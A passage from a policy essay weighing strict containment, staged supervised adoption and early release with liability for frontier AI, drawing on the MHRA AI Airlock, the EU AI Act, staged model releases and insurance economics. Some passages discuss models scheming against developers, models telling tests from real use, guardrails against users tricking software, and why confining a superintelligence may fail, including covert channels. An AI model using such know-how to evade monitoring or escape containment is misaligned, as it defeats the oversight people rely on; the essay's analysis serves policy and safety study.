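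Letting the system out is harder to justify, especially for the models in the open letter. The simplest kind of safety case is an "inability" argument, which shows that a model isn't capable of doing serious harm. Britain's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI have published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. But the argument fails, almost by definition, for a model that is good at hacking. Its developer has to argue either that outside controls would stop the model from doing harm, or that the model is aligned and wouldn't try.

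*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers tried to reuse a real safety case outside the company that wrote it. Google DeepMind had argued that "scheming", meaning a model secretly working against its developers, could not cause severe harm in any internal use at Google. The researchers tested whether a customer, RobotCorp, could rely on that argument for its own product. It mostly could not, because the argument was presented as one about the model's inability but assumed Google's oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model. An argument that the model is aligned would apply anywhere, but the researchers knew of no developer that had made one.

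Evidence from inside an air gap mainly shows how a system behaves inside an air gap, which is a serious problem for a rule that keeps systems isolated until they are safe to release. Developers could instead release a system gradually, with a new safety case for each new setting. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* expects that putting the burden on developers would encourage phased releases of this kind. Accepting phased releases would bring an advocate of strict containment close to supporting supervised adoption, but rejecting them would mean keeping a hacking-capable model isolated until somebody writes a convincing argument that the model is aligned.

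## The case for adopting AI by degrees under supervision

People who favour supervised adoption would learn how an AI system behaves in ordinary use by introducing it gradually. They would first give it to a few people or use it for a few tasks, and watch closely enough to catch the mistakes that could do harm there. If the evidence from that step was good, they would let the system do more or check it less often. If it wasn't, they would go back a step. The amount of checking would depend on the stakes, so a program that suggests meeting times could skip most of the steps required for a program that handles medicines.

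A British trial gives a small example of what closed tests miss. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, runs a scheme called the AI Airlock. One product in it, TORTUS, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), TORTUS had a guardrail against users tricking the software into tasks outside its job. The guardrail worked well in a virtual test environment but had no significant effect under real-world conditions, because real users weren't trying to trick the software.

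Even so, about 39% of real-world notes went beyond the product's stated purpose without active guardrails, and about 20% did with guardrails on. Closed testing had some value, since a different mechanism, which removes invented content from the notes, worked equally well in both settings. But the virtual test alone could not have shown which of the two results would hold up.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that general models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Gradual adoption only partly solves this, because a model that can recognise a test may also recognise a small, closely watched trial. The trial would still give it fewer clues, since the users and tasks are real.

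Under supervised adoption, some failures will reach real people. That is tolerable only if people can absorb and repair the worst failure at each step. A prescribing tool used on one ward can harm that ward's patients, but the hospital can switch it off. For a model that can attack a power grid, even the first step outside containment may be too dangerous, which is why the 420 scientists asked for air gaps around such models.

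### How a regulatory sandbox works

Britain's financial regulator started the first regulatory sandbox, or supervised product trial, in 2016. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty for financial start-ups and attracted investment. The EU's AI Act now requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one, though firms take part voluntarily.

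Any firm that meets the selection criteria may apply to join a regulatory sandbox. The European Commission's *Article 58* requires those criteria to be transparent and fair, gives the authority three months to answer, and lets small firms in free of charge. The Commission's draft rules would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are being significantly modified, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

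The firm and the authority then agree on a written plan. Under the draft rules, the plan sets out objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards. If it includes tests in real-world conditions, they must specifically agree on the terms of those tests, including protections for health, safety and fundamental rights.

Under Article 57 of the Act, as amended (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), the authority both advises and supervises the firm. It explains what the law requires, helps the firm identify risks, and checks whether the measures against them work. The firm must deal adequately with any significant risk that turns up. If it can't, the authority may suspend the tests, or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently.

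A firm in a sandbox pays no administrative fines for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same applies to other laws if the regulators responsible for them took an active part in the supervision. But the firm remains liable for damage to third parties, so a patient injured by the experiment can still sue.

When the firm leaves, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and the results. If the firm asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed. Other authorities must take both documents "positively into account", which should speed up the formal check that every high-risk system needs before sale. The documents don't replace that check. The exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree.

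Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but an amendment in July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Many countries needed the extra year. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working AI sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had announced nothing. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to write guidelines for other firms, which it published in December 2025.

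Britain's AI Airlock is smaller but has published more detailed findings. It took in four products in its pilot phase and seven in its second, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and had 51 applicants. Each product went through up to three kinds of test:

- In a *simulation*, doctors, regulators, engineers and patients' representatives work through invented scenarios around a table.
- In a *virtual* test, the firm runs the product on controlled data.
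- In a *real-world* test, the product runs in the setting it was made for, but separately from any decision about a patient. The MHRA allows only past or synthetic data here, so this is still well short of a clinical trial.

Only three of the seven products went beyond the simulation. The testing lasted about five months, but the scheme's technical experts thought 6 to 12 months would have been more appropriate.

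The Airlock also found that a product can gradually become a different kind of product. Numan, a company that sells weight-loss support, brought an AI system to one of the workshops. Its features included blood results reviewed by a clinician, a long-term memory, and advice tailored to the patient's condition. Each seemed low-risk, but once participants considered them together, the product looked less like a wellness app and more like a medical device. A regulator who approves each feature separately would miss this change.

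The Airlock exists mainly to show the MHRA where its rules fail, and it isn't a fast route to market. Participants' most consistent complaint was that they wanted its lessons turned into clear guidance. MHRA's *AI Airlock* announces a third phase, launched in October 2026, on oversight after a product is on sale. It also announces a separate sandbox for AI in mental health, which opened to applicants in November.

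### Human oversight as a legal duty

A sandbox is temporary, so supervised adoption also needs rules for the years of ordinary use that follow. Article 14 of the AI Act is the best-known attempt at such rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, which are either stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement, or AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law.

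The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. It must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

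The fourth paragraph is the most concrete. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than one should
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
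- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. EU or national lawmakers who consider two checks disproportionate can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

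The article requires that people be able to understand, overrule and stop the system, but not that they approve every output. How often they must check it depends on the risk. This is compatible with loosening supervision gradually, but a company could also satisfy much of the text by providing a good manual and a stop button, even if nobody ever used the button. A separate article requires the customer to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

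*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the clause on automation bias is especially hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a developer warned users about the bias, but will find it much harder to establish whether a tired user was "aware" of it. The paper finds that the Act puts the duty mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system.

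None of this applies yet. Stand-alone systems were due to come under Article 14 in August 2026, but a week before the deadline the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products, among which the National Law Review includes medical devices, is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

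### Staged release, from GPT-2 to models that can hack

Developers can also adopt the step-by-step approach without a law requiring it. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

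Many researchers thought the caution was overdone, and some called it a publicity stunt. The method also had two weaknesses. Two computer science graduates published their own reconstruction of the full model in August, so the delay was shorter in effect than OpenAI's schedule suggested. And as with any open-weight model, OpenAI could not recall a version after releasing it, so if serious misuse had appeared in June, it could only have withheld the larger versions.

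The limited releases of 2026 differ on that second point. The models run on the developers' own computers or those of a cloud provider, so the developer can cut off a customer. The steps also depend on who the user is. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a group of technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies that the internet depends on and the maintainers of widely used free software came first, so that they could fix their own code and share what they learned.

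A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever gets it first has an advantage. Staging the release so that defenders get it first would make sense even if the developer had nothing left to learn about what the model could do.

Anthropic then widened access in stages. According to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, then gave newer versions to small groups of vetted partners, and finally opened programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply. The US government also restricted one version for a time. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The safeguards made little difference on a test of scientific tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2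 scored 75.3%.

OpenAI began a similar pilot in February, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and offering the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies the approach in terms close to supervised adoption: "We learn the most by putting these systems into the world carefully". The company also said that it did not think anyone should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it preferred objective checks of identity and purpose.

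The steps can be very uneven. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders two tiers of access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, the ordinary model answered 1.5% of advanced security requests, the lower tier answered 2%, and the upper tier, with a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95%. The lower tier may help more with routine work, but the step to the upper tier removes almost all of the restriction on advanced work. A defender's record in the lower tier therefore reveals little about what that defender would do in the upper one.

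### One product through every stage

Suppose a company has built an AI system that reads a hospital patient's record and proposes a drug, a dose and a schedule. The table shows how a hospital could adopt it in stages. The stages are modelled on the Airlock's settings and continue into real care. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move up | What moves it back |
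|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | The system prescribes for past and invented patients, including traps such as allergies, failing kidneys and clashing drugs | No potentially fatal error in 3,000 cases, as judged by pharmacists who don't know whether a doctor or the system wrote each prescription | Any such error: the developer fixes the cause and starts again with new cases |
| Silent running | The system drafts for real patients, but the doctors never see the drafts and prescribe as usual | No potentially fatal error in 30,000 drafts, and fewer lesser errors than the doctors made for the same patients | A type of error that the simulated cases missed: back to simulation |
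| Use with sign-off | The doctor sees each draft and must approve, change or reject it | Patients do at least as well as before, and doctors catch nearly all the errors that testers plant in the drafts | A serious error that reaches a patient, or a fall in the share of planted errors that doctors catch: back to silent running |
| Use with spot checks | Low-risk drafts, such as repeats of a drug at the same dose, take effect directly, and a pharmacist checks one in 20 at random | There is no higher stage, and riskier drugs stay at sign-off | A serious error, a missed round of checks or a rise in minor errors: back to sign-off. A new version of the model: back to silent running |

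The figures of 3,000 and 30,000 come from the chance of seeing no fatal errors in a run of cases. If a system makes a fatal error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So 3,000 cases without a fatal error support, with 95% confidence, a true rate below 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 support a rate below 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the cases resemble future patients and that the pharmacists notice every error.

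The same arithmetic shows a drawback of loosening oversight. A hospital that writes 300 prescriptions a day and checks them all collects 30,000 checked cases in 100 days. If it checks one in 20, collecting that many takes about five and a half years. The checks are a safeguard, but the hospital also learns from them, so it learns more slowly just when the system has more freedom. It should therefore gather most of its evidence before the last step.

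Each stage can also reveal something the one before it can't. Silent running shows how the system handles real records, which are messier than test cases, but not how doctors react to its drafts, because they never see them. The sign-off stage tests their reactions with planted errors, which a pharmacist knows about and stops before they reach the ward. If doctors stop noticing these errors, their signatures no longer protect patients, even though the system has not become any worse.

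The MHRA found reason to expect this. On real-world data TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989, or roughly one wrong item in 90, and workshop participants noted that users may scrutinise such a reliable product less over time. The agency now considers that human oversight changes over a product's life and itself needs monitoring. Participants suggested tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit. Both are indirect measures, since a doctor may also review quickly and change little because the draft is good.

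Someone also has to set the standard the AI must meet. In the Airlock's discussions, some experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves. Participants preferred a measure that combines how often errors happen with how serious they are. This is essential for prescriptions, because if only frequency were measured, a misspelt instruction and a tenfold overdose would each count as one error.

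The last stage would need the regulator's agreement and, in most health systems, probably a change in the rules on who may prescribe. One possible model for the regulator's part is a "predetermined change control plan", in which the regulator or its delegate agrees, when first assessing a device, which later changes the maker can introduce without a new assessment. In one Airlock workshop, the makers of a skin-cancer tool called DeepX AI explored whether such a plan could cover staged reductions in how often a clinician has to confirm the tool's output. British law doesn't yet formally provide for these plans.

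### Whether supervision turns into a formality

Returning to an earlier stage of adoption is easy to plan for but much harder to do once a product earns money. The company would lose revenue, the hospital has rearranged its staff around the tool, and the regulator has publicly supported the scheme. Supervisors could keep reporting problems that nobody is willing to act on.

There are already some grounds for this worry. In the Airlock, the MHRA helped design the tests, but the firms carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and analysed the results, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to explore the rules, but the results would be weak evidence for relaxing a safeguard. Under Article 57, the EU's sandboxes are meant to encourage innovation and speed up access to the market, so the same officials must promote a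 product and be ready to stop it. Marcelin warns that firms may choose the country with the least stringent sandbox. The EU also postponed its rules for high-risk systems when they were about to take effect, citing late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected.

Commercial growth can also weaken supervision without anyone deciding to weaken it. In April, OpenAI warned that it may know less about who is using a model, and for what, when customers reach the model through another company's platform. In August, it allowed firms such as IBM and Cisco to build its security models into their own products and services. The change may help many more defenders, but it also gives more of the vetting to companies that profit from each new customer.

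Supporters of supervised adoption reply that the conditions for each step should be fixed in advance, and that someone must have the power to withdraw the product. If the hospital and the company agree before the trial that a falling catch rate ends the sign-off stage, nobody has to argue for ending it later, when money is at stake. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows that this can work even inside a company. OpenAI had defined levels of hacking ability beforehand, and in August it delayed Astra, a major release, after the model reached the "critical" level in testing. GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only the "high" level and went to vetted users. But OpenAI wrote those levels, ran the tests and could have changed its mind, so the safeguard depended on the company's willingness to keep to it.

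Fixed conditions are more convincing when someone other than the seller measures the results. They also work better for products whose failures can be listed in advance. A hospital can define a wrong dose and count how often it happens. Nobody can list every way that a general model that writes code, gives advice and runs errands might fail, so fixed conditions will miss some failures. Even in the narrower case of TORTUS, the guardrail passed its test because the testers had anticipated the wrong kind of user.

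The power to withdraw a product also weakens as people come to depend on it. An authority can suspend a trial on one ward without much disruption. If every hospital in a country uses the tool and junior doctors have never prescribed without it, a sudden withdrawal could injure more patients than the fault that prompted it. Hospitals can limit this problem by keeping enough trained staff and regularly working for a day without the system, as many already practise for computer failures. But these precautions use up part of the savings hospitals bought the system for, and they are an obvious thing to cut when budgets are tight.

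## The case for early release and against holding AI back

Supporters of early release would let a company put an AI system on the market without prior approval. If the system hurts someone, the company pays compensation under ordinary law and fixes the product. Few people in power want this for every kind of AI. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang prefers existing laws to new AI rules but would stop a lab from shipping something it can't control. Supporters mostly agree that a company should be free to release its system unless someone has a good reason to stop it, which puts the burden of proof on critics.

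### The US administration's reasons

The position's most powerful supporter is the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave its reasons in New Delhi in February in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He calls slow adoption the main obstacle to AI's benefits, and blames it in America on a lack of public trust and uncertainty about future rules. He accepts that governments need some rules to earn that trust, and wants them to update their existing rules for each sector and use.

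He rejects policy that focuses on safety and "speculative risks". He thinks such policy weakens competition, protects the biggest companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thinks centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

The administration took the same position at the United Nations in September. President Trump said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* adds that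 he urged each country to make laws for its own people. So the administration objects most firmly to a pause and to international control. These objections do not rule out national rules, and the administration has itself restricted some releases.

Trump also compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about global warming (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). This is a weak argument, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing the warming, and even if some campaigners exaggerated how fast the climate would change, that wouldn't show anything about AI.

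Kratsios made a better argument on Fox News, that companies that believe their technology is unsafe can just stop without anyone forcing them. (The Chinese news site ifeng reported the remark, citing Business Insider.) The labs' employees answer that no company can realistically slow down alone. And a company that wrongly believes its technology is safe won't stop, though its failures may hurt people who never bought its product.

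### People whom a delay would harm

If an AI tool that reads medical scans would prevent 400 deaths a year, delaying it for six more months of testing would lead to about 200 preventable deaths. These deaths would not be reported as a result of the delay, because nobody would know which patients the tool could have saved. The useful work that an isolated model could have done goes unreported too. Officials who are blamed for faulty products but not for late ones have a strong incentive to be too cautious.

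This argument proves that delay does harm, but whether the delay is justified depends on how many lives testing would save. If the extra testing had a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would have killed 1,000 people, it would save 100 lives on average, while the delay would lead to 200 deaths. If the fault would have killed 5,000, testing would save 500 lives on average and be well worth the delay.

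How much people lose by waiting also depends on what they already have. A hospital with no scan reader loses the tool's whole benefit while it waits. Someone waiting for a new general-purpose model usually has the previous one, and loses only the difference between the two. The argument for early release is therefore stronger with a new medical tool than with the next version of a chatbot, unless that version can do something important that the old one can't.

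Kratsios compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks people abandoned for decades when it could have been a foundation for abundance. The comparison has some merit, since coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear reactors do for the same amount of electricity. But people turned against reactors partly because of accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers how an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania reactor, would affect the industry. Every AI company's reputation would suffer, but each company counts only its own share of that damage when deciding how much to spend on prevention, so it spends too little.

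Public trust, which Kratsios himself considers a limit on adoption, is already low. In an August Pew survey that ifeng cites, more than half of respondents were more worried than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A serious accident after a hasty release could delay AI's benefits much longer than testing would have.

### Risks that nobody can estimate

Yicai's editorial of 7 October 2026, *如何监管AI？人类必须迈过一道坎* (roughly, "How should AI be regulated?"), opposes slowing AI down by law because nobody can know in advance how likely a future technology's various harms are. The writer compares it to setting up navigation marks for something that doesn't exist yet, and fears that regulators would stop inventions before they could develop. If the developers can't quantify the risks, the writer adds, outsiders with less information certainly can't. The editorial prefers industry self-discipline,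 supported by clear property rights and responsibility for harm.

Huang attacks the forecasts themselves. Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk of AI causing human extinction within the next few decades at 10% to 20%. Huang called that figure "not grounded on science", according to Constantin. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that such predictions "are hurtful", Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*. Huang has a point about the number, which is a judgement not based on accident records or a tested theory. But his own forecast of a zero chance that AI ends the world by 2030 has no better basis.

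Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If people heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, they wouldn't get on. The argument doesn't need an exact figure, but it assumes that staying off the bus is harmless. Someone having a heart attack might reasonably board it to get to hospital. But a company that releases a dangerous model, unlike a passenger, also makes the choice for everyone else.

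The argument from ignorance undermines both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that a system is safe either. Ignorance also makes self-discipline harder, because developers who can't tell where the danger lies don't know what to restrain. Compulsory disclosure would give outsiders some of the information they lack.

Yicai's argument is strongest against rules that try to steer technology years ahead. It is weaker against tests of a finished model, because people can examine it, though they will still miss some problems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that no list of risks drawn up beforehand can reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real-world use. It concludes, more modestly than Yicai, that prevention alone isn't enough and that the law should pay more attention to compensation and correction afterwards.

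The case for early release depends on whether correction will still be possible. Trout calls AI a classic case of the "Collingridge dilemma", after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, so much depends on it that they can hardly change it. Early release is a reasonable risk for a chatbot that its maker can alter overnight, but not for a system that hospitals or power grids will come to depend on.

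### Who holds the keys

Kratsios's complaint that safety rules protect incumbents rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If every developer had to pay $10 million for a safety assessment, the fee would be about a tenth of Cohere's annual revenue and a third of Mistral's, but less than a thousandth of what OpenAI expected to earn in 2025, by Trout's figures from the middle of that year. The large company might even welcome the rule, since it would deter new competitors. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports a similar suggestion from Huang that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" have motives of their own.

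Containment can also concentrate power. A model considered too dangerous to release still runs on its developer's computers, where staff, chosen customers and perhaps a government can use it. If the model is as powerful as its makers fear, these people gain a large advantage over everyone else. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies would control many of the contained models, told the UN Security Council that the world must not let one company or country concentrate the power of AI.

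Defenders of open-weight models offer the most direct solution, which is to give everyone a copy. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and warned of powers seeking "digital hegemony". Kratsios had told his Indian audience that American companies and open-source models would let countries adapt AI to their own languages and cultures. Once people have downloaded a model, neither its maker nor a foreign government can cut them off. Each official also wants the world to use his own country's technology, but open models still give real independence to countries that can't afford to train their own.

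These arguments are mostly about who should supervise AI and how, and much less about whether anyone should. A government can exempt small or weak systems, pay for the assessments itself, or give the job to a public body that doesn't sell AI. It can also require developers to report who uses a restricted model and for what.

Early release also doesn't stop power from concentrating. Kratsios boasted that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure this year. No start-up can match that, whatever the safety rules are. Open-weight models do spread power more widely, but the rest of the case for early release relies on correcting mistakes, and a company can't correct a model on a stranger's computer. If the stranger is anonymous, a victim may also have nobody to sue.

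### Rivals who don't wait

David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", thinks the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump as also seeing AI as a contest with China. On this view, a country that holds back alone doesn't make the world safer, because it lets someone else, perhaps someone less careful, build the technology first.

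A rule that slowed development by three months would use up between a third and a half of the lead, and the lead would soon be gone if this happened with every new generation of models. A rule that delayed only the *release* of a finished model would do less harm, because the company could keep using the model to develop the next one. It would lose customers and income, which matter, but would keep its technical position. Kratsios also hinted that foreign breakthroughs show "tell-tale signs of American innovation". If he means that rivals copy American models, early release could help them catch up.

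The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two countries does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the worst outcome for each is to hold back alone. Both then race, and both end up worse off than if they had agreed not to. Someone who accepts this picture has a good reason not to hold back alone, and an equally good reason to want an agreement that each side can check.

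The administration partly accepts this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" but wanted more cooperation between the United States and China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Kratsios told Fox News that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were essential and could be productive. Yicai's writer is more doubtful, and thinks global rules would be empty statements without a single authority with absolute power to enforce them. That is probably too demanding, because two leading countries could agree on a few things without a world regulator if each could tell whether the other was cheating.

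An agreement would not help if one side wanted to win whatever the consequences, or thought the risks were imaginary. Huang thinks the risks are mostly imaginary and sees racing as ordinary competition.

### Liability instead of permission

People who reject requiring permission before release still need a way to make companies careful. They usually propose liability, which makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. In the economists' ideal version, a company keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

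Liability suits people who doubt that regulators can predict risks. Suppose a company must pay for the damage its product causes, and the product has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 million of damage. The company should expect to pay $5 million a year on average. If a precaution costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of an accident, it saves $2.5 million a year, so the company will buy it. No official has to approve the product or know how it works. The company, which knows most about its product, decides what to do, and victims receive compensation even for harm of a kind nobody foresaw.

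The ideal version assumes that companies are rational and well informed, that the courts work properly, and that the company can pay. Lawyers call a company that can't pay "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell showed that companies disregard any liability greater than their assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his finding to AI legal services.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a product with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the company's is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than it has. The company would therefore lose money by spending $15 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would save society far more than it cost.

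Victims may also be unable to prove their case. The product may be an agent that combines one company's model, another company's software and a customer's instructions, and nobody may be able to explain why it acted as it did. If victims of the $500 million accident could prove their case only one time in five, the company's expected bill would fall from $5 million to $1 million. The $2 million precaution would then save it just $500,000, and it would no longer buy it. Both weaknesses fit in one formula:

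expected payment = *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *p* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that the victims can prove their case, *H* is the harm and *A* is the most the company can pay. The deterrent is as strong as it should be only if the victims are certain to be able to prove their case (*q* = 1) and the company can pay for all the harm (*A* ≥ *H*).

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* adds two practical obstacles. Companies that sell AI legal services often limit their liability in the contract. Their customers also turn to AI because they can't afford a lawyer, and they would need a lawyer to sue.

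How many AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout tests them against a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. In mid-2025 most of the specialised AI start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money from investors. Both have grown a great deal since, so they may now be able to pay more easily. But an AI system could cause far more than $20 billion of harm, and in the worst disasters people fear, nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

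### How insurance could narrow the gap

Governments can raise the amount a company is able to pay by requiring it to hold a minimum amount of capital before it sells a risky product, or by making it buy insurance. If the $1 billion company had to buy $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least $20 million a year, because the insurer would face a one-in-1,000 chance of paying the full amount. If the insurer dropped the charge once the danger was gone, the $15 million precaution would pay for itself.

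An insured company has less reason to be careful if the insurer doesn't notice its precautions, because its premium stays the same and somebody else will pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting the company, making it pay part of any loss, or refusing cover unless it follows certain practices. Trout finds that insurers have sometimes reduced harm this way and sometimes failed, for example by underpricing risks to win customers or by encouraging companies to meet formal requirements without reducing risk.

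The present insurance market covers mostly small harms. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. He proposes making a few major developers insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. He would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't pay for the research.

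The difficulty of proving a claim needs a separate remedy. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that insurance settles who pays, but the law still has to settle who is responsible and why. Lawmakers could drop the requirement to prove carelessness, or make one company, such as the model's developer, liable for the whole chain. Trout thinks either change would work well alongside insurance. Victims would still have to show that an AI system caused the harm. *Acting with AI* also describes a proposal for guarantee funds, which would compensate people when even that is hard to prove.

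These remedies make liability much more convincing, but they bring back some of what supporters of early release wanted to avoid. A high capital requirement shuts out small companies, just as an expensive safety assessment does. An insurer has to put a price on risks that Yicai's writer thinks nobody can estimate. And if the law forbids companies to sell without insurance, an insurer can keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it, as effectively as a regulator could.

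## The view that containment cannot be the main answer

Some people worry about advanced AI as much as supporters of strict containment do, but expect containment to fail against the most capable systems. Some of them would not build those systems, while others would rely on giving them trustworthy aims. Both groups are mainly concerned with *superintelligence*. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, defines it in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) as AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks.

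### Why the keepers would miss the gaps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, asks readers of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster. In one of the chief executive's working days, the staff would do nearly five months of work, so most orders would arrive too late to matter. A superintelligence would also do things its keepers couldn't understand. Aguirre compares these keepers to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws told the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't follow the business or object to anything.

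In support, he cites the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's law that, roughly, a controller needs as many different responses as the system has ways of acting. If a system can act in *N* ways and its controller has *M* responses, the controller can't narrow the possible results to fewer than *N*/*M*. A controller with 10 responses to 1,000 possible actions therefore faces at least 100 different results, most of them presumably unwanted.

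But the calculation assumes that responding the same way to two different actions leads to two different results. An off switch doesn't fit that assumption, because it has the same result whatever the system was doing. Containment can therefore work even when the keeper understands little, as long as the switch works and the keeper knows when to use it. Aguirre himself says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", since mathematicians haven't checked the results in this area as thoroughly as those in pure mathematics.

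In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy starts from computer security and also concludes that long-term, secure confinement is unlikely. He draws on Butler Lampson's 1973 paper, which gave four rules for confining a program. First, the program must not call any other program. Second, if it does call an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. Third, the person running the confined program must be able to determine everything it puts into its channels, both the legitimate ones, such as a text screen, and the covert ones, which nobody meant to carry information. Fourth, a supervisor must ensure that whatever the program puts into the covert channels matches what that person specified.

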